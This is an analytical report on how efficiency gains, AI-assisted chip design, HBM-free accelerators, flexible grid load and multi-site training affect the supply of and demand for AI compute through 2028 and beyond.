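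The number of chip-hours was plausible. V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

An H800 could do that many in 2.79 million hours at about 33% of its usual peak speed, which is an ordinary rate.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Its free app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and many people took $5.6 million to be the full cost of a frontier model. On 27 January NVIDIA's shares fell 17%, wiping out almost $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss in American history. Investors seemed to reason that if a good model needed so few chips, the labs had ordered too many.

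Some people in the industry disagreed at once. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that the use of AI would soar as it became cheaper, and cited the Jevons paradox. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

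Demand for chips kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much new AI compute was installed in 2025 as in 2024. NVIDIA became the first company worth $4 trillion in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

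The investors who sold in January were wrong about future chip sales, but the boom doesn't prove that DeepSeek's efficiency raised demand. Cloud companies had planned much of their 2025 spending before R1 came out, and better models were attracting new customers anyway.

### When does cheaper AI need more chips?

Whether an efficiency gain raises or lowers the need for compute depends on how strongly people respond to price. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g and the provider passes the whole saving on, so that the price falls to 1/g of what it was. If the elasticity is a constant ε, then

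new use ÷ old use = g^ε

Each unit of use now needs only 1/g as much compute, so

new compute ÷ old compute = g^(ε − 1)

Compute demand falls if ε is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. With a fourfold gain in efficiency, two cases come out like this:

| | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Falls to a quarter | Falls to a quarter |
| Use | Doubles | Rises 8-fold |
| Compute needed | Halves | Doubles |

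The first case might describe a company that uses AI to sort its incoming mail. It has only so much mail, so a lower price gives it little reason to buy more. Writing software may be closer to the second case, because companies want many programs they can't afford. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that more work becomes worth doing when the cost of useful intelligence falls, but it gives no estimate of the elasticity. OpenAI has an interest in the second case being true, since it has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

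Rising chip sales don't reveal the elasticity either, because demand can also grow at an unchanged price. If better models and new customers multiply demand by d, then

new compute ÷ old compute = d × g^(ε − 1)

If d is 3, compute in the first case rises by 50% instead of falling by half, even though people respond weakly to price.

Z.ai's total serving costs must have risen about eightfold in 2026, because its token volume grew 40-fold while its cost per token fell by 80%. Z.ai had doubled its prices, so most of the growth in tokens must have come from better models or a larger market.

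The formula also assumes that anyone willing to pay can get service, which was often untrue in 2026. Suppose a lab has chips for a million simultaneous agents and its customers want three million. If the lab doubles its efficiency, it can run two million, and all its chips are still in use. The whole efficiency gain then goes into more deployment, whatever the elasticity. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). While that lasts, efficiency gains are unlikely to leave many chips idle.

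New abilities can also use up the computation that efficiency saves before it can serve additional users. Claude Fable 5.1 writes 11 times as many tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest. If the computation per token fell to a quarter of its current level and a customer moved from the lowest setting to the highest, each task would need almost three times as much computation as before. The customer would get better work, but the provider could serve fewer such customers with the same chips.

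The labs are also heavy users of their own models. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year. But it suggests that a lab with spare capacity can quickly find a use for it, which may not be serving the public.

### If everyone gets the same improvement

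Efficiency can greatly increase the total amount of AI work without changing who does most of it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the largest, gets better performance from the compute it already has. Companies that invest heavily in compute can therefore keep reaching new capabilities first while older capabilities spread to other developers.

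The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. If both sides use the same share of their compute for training, Ho and colleagues' equation puts the difference at 0.168 × ln(16), or 0.47 capability units. A sixfold improvement in efficiency shared by everyone adds 0.30 units to both sides, so the gap stays at 0.47. But if efficiency improves sixfold each year, a lab with a sixteenth of the compute can train a model as good as today's leader in about 19 months.

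The ratio of companies' inference capacities also stays the same when they all adopt the same efficiency gains. If one company can run four million agents and another one million, and both adopt software that doubles their output, they can run eight million and two million. A forecast that left out the software would underestimate the amount of AI work by a factor of two but still rank the companies correctly.

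Some efficiency techniques, such as 4-bit arithmetic, need particular hardware, so owners of older chips gain less from them even when everyone knows the method. If most customers want only a model that is good enough, being able to offer one can also matter more than leading at the frontier. A company with modest infrastructure might then take much of the market for routine work, though it would still need enough chips to serve it.

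### If one lab keeps it secret

A secret efficiency improvement can change which company can run more agents. Suppose the smaller of those two companies finds a way to run five times as many agents on the same chips. It can now run five million to its rival's four million, with no change to its power contracts or buildings. The advantage lasts only until the rival finds the same method or one as good, which would let it run 20 million.

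How long an improvement takes to reach rivals probably depends on the kind of improvement. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that such a short lag is evidence that better data drives progress, because a rival can collect a model's answers through its public interface but can't see the techniques used to train it. But rivals can also learn techniques from published work. Developers of open models have described many of their methods in detail, and a lab can adopt the Muon optimizer by reading about it.

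Followers also save money by waiting. ChinaTalk points out that frontier labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice environments, which suppliers often sell more cheaply months later. The Institute for Progress expects a 16-fold lead in compute to be worth about 13 months and thinks distillation lets followers recover about half of that. With the slope and the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues found, the same lead would be worth ten months. Both estimates rest on little data, but neither is evidence that a typical secret protects a lab for years.

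AI developers may be able to keep their secrets for longer in future. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk doubts these measures will be enough, partly because customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses.

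Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things its rivals don't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying it could speed up other developers. McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), calling the details commercially sensitive and a possible roadmap for others. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large Anthropic's advantage is, or how much of it would remain if a researcher moved to another lab.

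Labs short of compute have a strong motive to make their models more efficient. But Epoch AI's Anson Ho, cited by ChinaTalk, sees little reason to expect them to make software discoveries faster than labs with more compute, which can run more experiments. If Ho is right, efficiency gains that labs keep secret will more often widen the lead of companies with good infrastructure than overturn it.

Efficiency gains in inference may be easier to hide than those in training. Distillation copies what a model can do, but not the software that runs it efficiently. Customers see prices and speeds, which are only indirect evidence of efficiency. OpenAI, for example, says GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Fable 5 on a coding index at less than half the cost. That could mean OpenAI serves twice as much work per chip, or that Anthropic was charging a higher margin while it was short of capacity.

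## Can AI and new engineering expand the physical supply?

More efficient models get more work out of the chips a company already has. Engineers can also try to ease the physical limits by designing chips faster, avoiding scarce parts or getting sites connected to the grid sooner. AI already helps with some of this work, and if it helped enough, a supply forecast based on today's factories and power contracts would be too low.

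### AI that tunes software for existing machines

The quickest gains come from using wasted capacity on existing machines. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models build on the best ones. The method suits problems where a computer can score the answer, such as making a piece of code run faster.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the same saving on its AI chips would be about 35,000 H100e. At OpenAI's ratio of about 900 H100e per megawatt, that would be nearly 40 megawatts of chips that Google would not have to buy or power. The 0.7% also covers ordinary servers, so the saving on AI chips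 may be different.

AlphaEvolve also improved some kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a chip. One that multiplies large matrices for Gemini became 23% faster, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1%. The general rule is

saving in total time = kernel's share of total time × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast cuts its running time by 19%, so it must have taken up only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve's best kernel result was a speed-up of up to 32.5% in FlashAttention, a widely used program for part of the Transformer. The total time this saves also depends on FlashAttention's share of the running time.

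*KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, gives a much larger figure. Its AI agents write kernels for chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Meta, and the best kernel ran 17 times as fast as the standard PyTorch version. But that speedup applies to only one part of a program, and Meta uses these kernels in models that choose advertisements, not in frontier language models.

The agents may matter more for chips that a company owns but can't easily use. Meta's advertising models rely on more than 200 kinds of data preparation. If a new chip lacks a kernel for one of them, Meta has to do that step on separate servers or hold the model back. With separate servers, 99% of requests finished within 97 milliseconds, up from 61 and close to Meta's limit of 100. An expert takes two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for each type of chip, while the agents take hours. Owners of older NVIDIA chips and of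 Huawei's chips have a similar problem with large language models, so they could gain more from such tools than Google does. Once the software is close to a chip's physical limits, though, a company needs more chips.

### A chip designed in nine months

OpenAI (2026) says that it and Broadcom took nine months to get its first accelerator, Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. This usually takes 1.5 to 2 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work, but the companies haven't said by how much. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses a lot of circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, which saves time without any AI.

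Google also uses AI in chip design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the AI system of the same name as a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months.

After tape-out, a new chip still has to be manufactured, tested and installed. OpenAI had samples of the Jalapeño chip running in its laboratory by 24 June 2026. An accelerator takes about 16 weeks to make, so tape-out was probably no later than early March. Design work began by about June 2025. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had started shipping the chip by its third quarter, and OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of the year. Even this unusually fast project would therefore take about 19 months from first design to first use.

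Jalapeño faces the same shortages as other accelerators. Sam Altman visited South Korea and Taiwan in autumn 2026 to meet the heads of chip and memory companies. *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, cites reports that Jalapeño uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process and may use Samsung's HBM4. It also cites TrendForce's forecast that the average price of HBM will rise by 121% in 2027. The chips also need data centres. According to CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*, OpenAI was in talks in December to put about 300 megawatts of them in a data centre whose developer was still negotiating loans at interest rates in the high teens.

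A new design can still add capacity if it does more work with the same power, silicon and memory. OpenAI says Jalapeño's performance per watt is "substantially better" than that of the best current chips, but it gave no figure in June. If the gain were 50%, those 300 megawatts would do the work of 450. Faster design would also let chipmakers adapt sooner to changes in how models work, though it wouldn't produce more wafers.

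### Chips that need no HBM

Some companies avoid the memory shortage by designing chips without HBM. Groq and Cerebras keep a model's parameters in SRAM, a fast type of memory on the processor itself. These chips can serve a single user very quickly because they read the parameters so fast. A recent Groq chip reads its memory at 150 terabytes a second, about 19 times as fast as NVIDIA's B200.

But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. The same Groq chip holds only about half a gigabyte, and Cerebras's WSE-3, a single processor made from a whole wafer, holds 44 gigabytes. At four bits per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs about 800 gigabytes for its parameters alone, enough to fill three of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs, 19 Cerebras wafers or 1,600 Groq chips. The comparison is a little unfair, because 19 wafers also have far more computing power than three GPUs. But the conversations of many users also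 need memory, and storing them in SRAM is expensive.

NVIDIA paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and has chosen to combine Groq's chips with its own GPUs. The GPUs hold the conversations in HBM, while Groq's chips speed up generating responses. The combined system still needs HBM but can produce more high-speed output from each gigabyte.

Chip designs that avoid HBM and TSMC's CoWoS packaging make counts of either less informative. Groq's and Cerebras's chips use neither, so an analyst who estimated the world's accelerators from HBM or CoWoS counts would miss them. An analyst could also mistake a slowdown in HBM orders for weaker demand when buyers had only switched designs. HBM supply is already a poor guide to Huawei's output because half of the company's 2026 chips use slower memory instead.

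Elsewhere the error is probably still small. OpenAI's first agreement with Cerebras, in January 2026, was for 750 megawatts by 2028, while OpenAI has committed to roughly 12 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems through 2030. Chips without HBM, such as those from Cerebras and Groq, also need wafers, power and buildings. Cerebras uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process and Groq has turned to Samsung's factories, so both avoid the worst of the competition for 3-nanometre wafers. They could add to the world's supply, though a large increase would need more wafers from those factories too.

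### Data centres that cut their load at peak hours

Power grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, which may last only a few hours, so many power plants and lines have spare capacity for most of the year. A data centre that can reduce its draw during the peaks can use this capacity, and the utility may be able to connect it before building anything new.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much constant load the existing US power system could add if the new users cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the peak that planners already prepare for. It calculates this separately for 22 regions that together serve 95% of the country's peak demand.

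| Share of yearly electricity use given up | Equivalent full shutdown | New load the grid could take | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 hours | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 44 hours | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 88 hours | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

Most cuts would be partial. Norris explains in Latitude Media's *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare* that data centres would have to cut their power use for about 85 hours a year on average, but could keep at least half their load running for 73 of those hours. For an AI company, connecting even a few months earlier is worth far more than the 0.25% of a year's electricity it would lose.

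The 76 GW is an upper estimate for that level of cuts, because the analysis ignores limits on transmission lines and on how quickly power plants can start and stop. A region could have spare generation but no line able to carry it to the site. Norris and colleagues say the country will still need new plants and grid expansion. For Texas, they estimate only 10 GW at the 0.5% level, compared with more than 410 GW of connection requests. Even if all 76 GW were usable, it would cover only about two years of the data centre growth that SemiAnalysis forecasts after 2026.

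Their estimate is consistent with SemiAnalysis' view that spare dependable capacity will run out by 2027, because SemiAnalysis counts capacity available at the peak, while Norris and colleagues count what is available the rest of the time. PJM, for example, is already about 6.5 GW short of its target for the peak but could take 18 GW of flexible load at the 0.5% level.

Trials suggest that AI chips can respond quickly enough. In a 2025 test, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut an Oracle data centre's consumption by 25% at peak hours, according to Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*. A London test that December simulated more than 200 grid events. Engadget's *AI data centers could reduce power draw on demand, study says* reports that the site reached the requested level every time, with cuts of up to 40%. In one case it cut its load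 by 30% in 30 seconds, and in another it held a 10% cut for up to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran normally throughout. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, describes a test that recreated the surge in demand from kettles during a televised England–Germany football match.

But the London cluster had only 96 GPUs, according to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, and would have drawn about 0.2 to 0.3 megawatts. Emerald AI ran another demonstration in Oregon in 2026 and said that NVIDIA would open a 96-megawatt site in Virginia the same year. That site, at least 300 times as large, would be a much better test. A maximum cut of 40% would also be too little for the dozen or so hours a year when a data centre might have to cut its load by more than half. Batteries could cover some of the difference, because most cuts are short.

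The type of work affects how easily a site can cut its power use. A company can pause a training run for two hours with little harm, but people using a chatbot notice at once if it stops. A site that mainly serves users would have to send their requests to other sites, slow the service or rely on batteries.

Flexible load can shorten the wait for a connection, but electrical equipment is often the next limit. Norris and colleagues cite transformer waits of two to five years in 2024, up from less than one year in 2020, and waits of almost three years for high-voltage circuit breakers. A flexible site may avoid some upgrades elsewhere on the grid, but it still needs its own transformers.

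### Training spread over several sites

A company that can't get a gigawatt in one place may be able to get 200 megawatts at each of five sites. Serving users from five sites is easy, but training across them is harder because all the chips are adjusting the same model and have to keep combining their results.

Suppose several sites train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters together, and each sends the others two bytes per parameter, or 3.2 terabytes, after every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, each site has to send about 2.6 trillion bits a second, which requires very expensive fibre links. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining results with the others. With eight groups, the resulting model performed as well as one trained the ordinary way, while the groups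 exchanged 500 times less data. The same reduction would lower the requirement in the example to about 5 billion bits a second.

Those experiments used models with at most 400 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about the loss of quality at the frontier. Large companies have mostly chosen to build faster links instead. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin so they can work on the same training run.

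Five 200-megawatt sites need as much power and as many chips as a single one-gigawatt site, or slightly more if the sites spend time waiting for each other. Multi-site training therefore doesn't add to a company's total compute, though it may let the company use that compute sooner. It affects deployment indirectly, because a company that can train on scattered sites has less reason to reserve its largest one for training. The size of that site then becomes a poorer guide to the company's capacity for either training or deployment.

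### Could AI speed up the building of factories and power plants?

The most ambitious version of the objection is that AI will speed up construction and manufacturing. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) supposes that AI can do all human cognitive work and control robots. The number of workers now partly limits factory growth. If machines could do the work, the economy could put most of its output into making more machines, including more robots.

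Binder estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. If such an economy used its output to expand every industry it depends on, Binder finds that it could double about once a year, or in less than two years allowing for construction delays. These figures assume that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and Binder thinks better methods would make growth faster.

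*The Industrial Explosion* similarly estimates that robot factories could double in about a year. It also argues that in an earlier stage, AI directing human workers could alone raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That stage is more relevant to the next few data centres because it doesn't need robots. For example, AI instructions might help less experienced electricians do skilled work while the industry is hundreds of thousands of workers short. But the tenfold figure is an argument about what might be possible, and nobody has measured a gain like it on a building site.

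Binder's own model gives much slower growth at the start, because today's economy has few robots and few spare machine tools. If AI of this kind arrived immediately, electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, far faster than the 2% or 3% that grid planners cited by Norris and colleagues expect for US peak demand. Even at that rate, the power supply would not double until about the end of 2030, after the worst of the shortage that S&P Global expects.

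Robots may take longer than Binder expects. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* argues that output can't rise far above current trends until new factories open. Most robot parts are plentiful, but the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears used in joints, would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, 30 times the current output of about 17,000. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years. Reaching even 10 million a year would take about nine doublings, and robot production of all kinds has been doubling about every three years. Binder argues that investors would bid machinery and workers away from other industries. That could work for parts similar to those in cars, but companies would first have to convert factories to make the specialised ones.

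The other dispute is about permits. Binder argues that strict rules would only send construction to places with looser ones, as happened when xAI put turbines for its Memphis data centre in Mississippi. But moving a whole project means finding land, power and a grid connection elsewhere. The developers of Project Jupiter redesigned its power plant instead of leaving New Mexico. AI could prepare a permit application in a day, but that would not speed up court cases or public consultations.

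The strong version also depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Binder writes that current systems are not close to doing all human cognitive work. A forecaster who expects AI to reach that point soon should expect much faster growth in the 2030s, but has little reason to change an estimate of how many data centres will be running in 2028. Most of the largest ones are already under construction or waiting for equipment that manufacturers have yet to make.

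### How soon could an improvement found today matter?

The table shows estimates of when work that begins in December 2026 could first help serve users. The chip estimates assume that Jalapeño's ten months from tape-out to first deployment are typical.

| Starting point in December 2026 | Main steps | First use |
|---|---|---|
| A faster kernel or better scheduling rule | Testing and release | Early 2027 |
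| A circuit improvement in a chip ready for tape-out | 10 months to make, test and install | October 2027 |
| An order for more packaging equipment | 7 to 9 months for delivery, then 5 to 8 months to package and install chips | December 2027 to May 2028 |
| A new chip, designed as fast as Jalapeño | 9 months of design, then 10 months | July 2028 |
| A new chip, designed at the usual speed | 18 to 24 months of design, then 10 months | April to October 2029 |
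| A new gas plant on the grid | 4 years or more | End of 2030 or later |

Google has tried both kinds of improvement with the same AI system, AlphaEvolve. When Google announced it in May 2025, the scheduling rule had already been running for more than a year. AlphaEvolve had also simplified a circuit for a future TPU. Google hasn't said which TPU, but it may be the 8i, which Broadcom began shipping in volume in the quarter it reported in September 2026. If so, the circuit took at least a year from the announcement to reach production. AI also doesn't remove the risk of delay. According to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Broadcom's call with investors, Broadcom was shipping the 8i before MediaTek's version of the TPU, the 8t, even though work on the 8t had started earlier.

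Software also reaches more machines at once. A company can install a better kernel on every chip of the right type within weeks, but a new chip helps only where the company has installed it. Roughly,

gain in total capacity = gain per unit of power × share of power that uses the improvement

A company with one gigawatt for inference would gain 10% more capacity by early 2027 from software that raises output by 10% on all its chips. A new chip that does 50% more work per watt would add nothing until July 2028, even if designing it took no longer than designing Jalapeño. The company would then have to use the new chips for 200 of its 1,000 megawatts to get the same 10% gain. If it eventually used them everywhere, the gain would be 50%, which may be more than software alone could achieve on the old chips.
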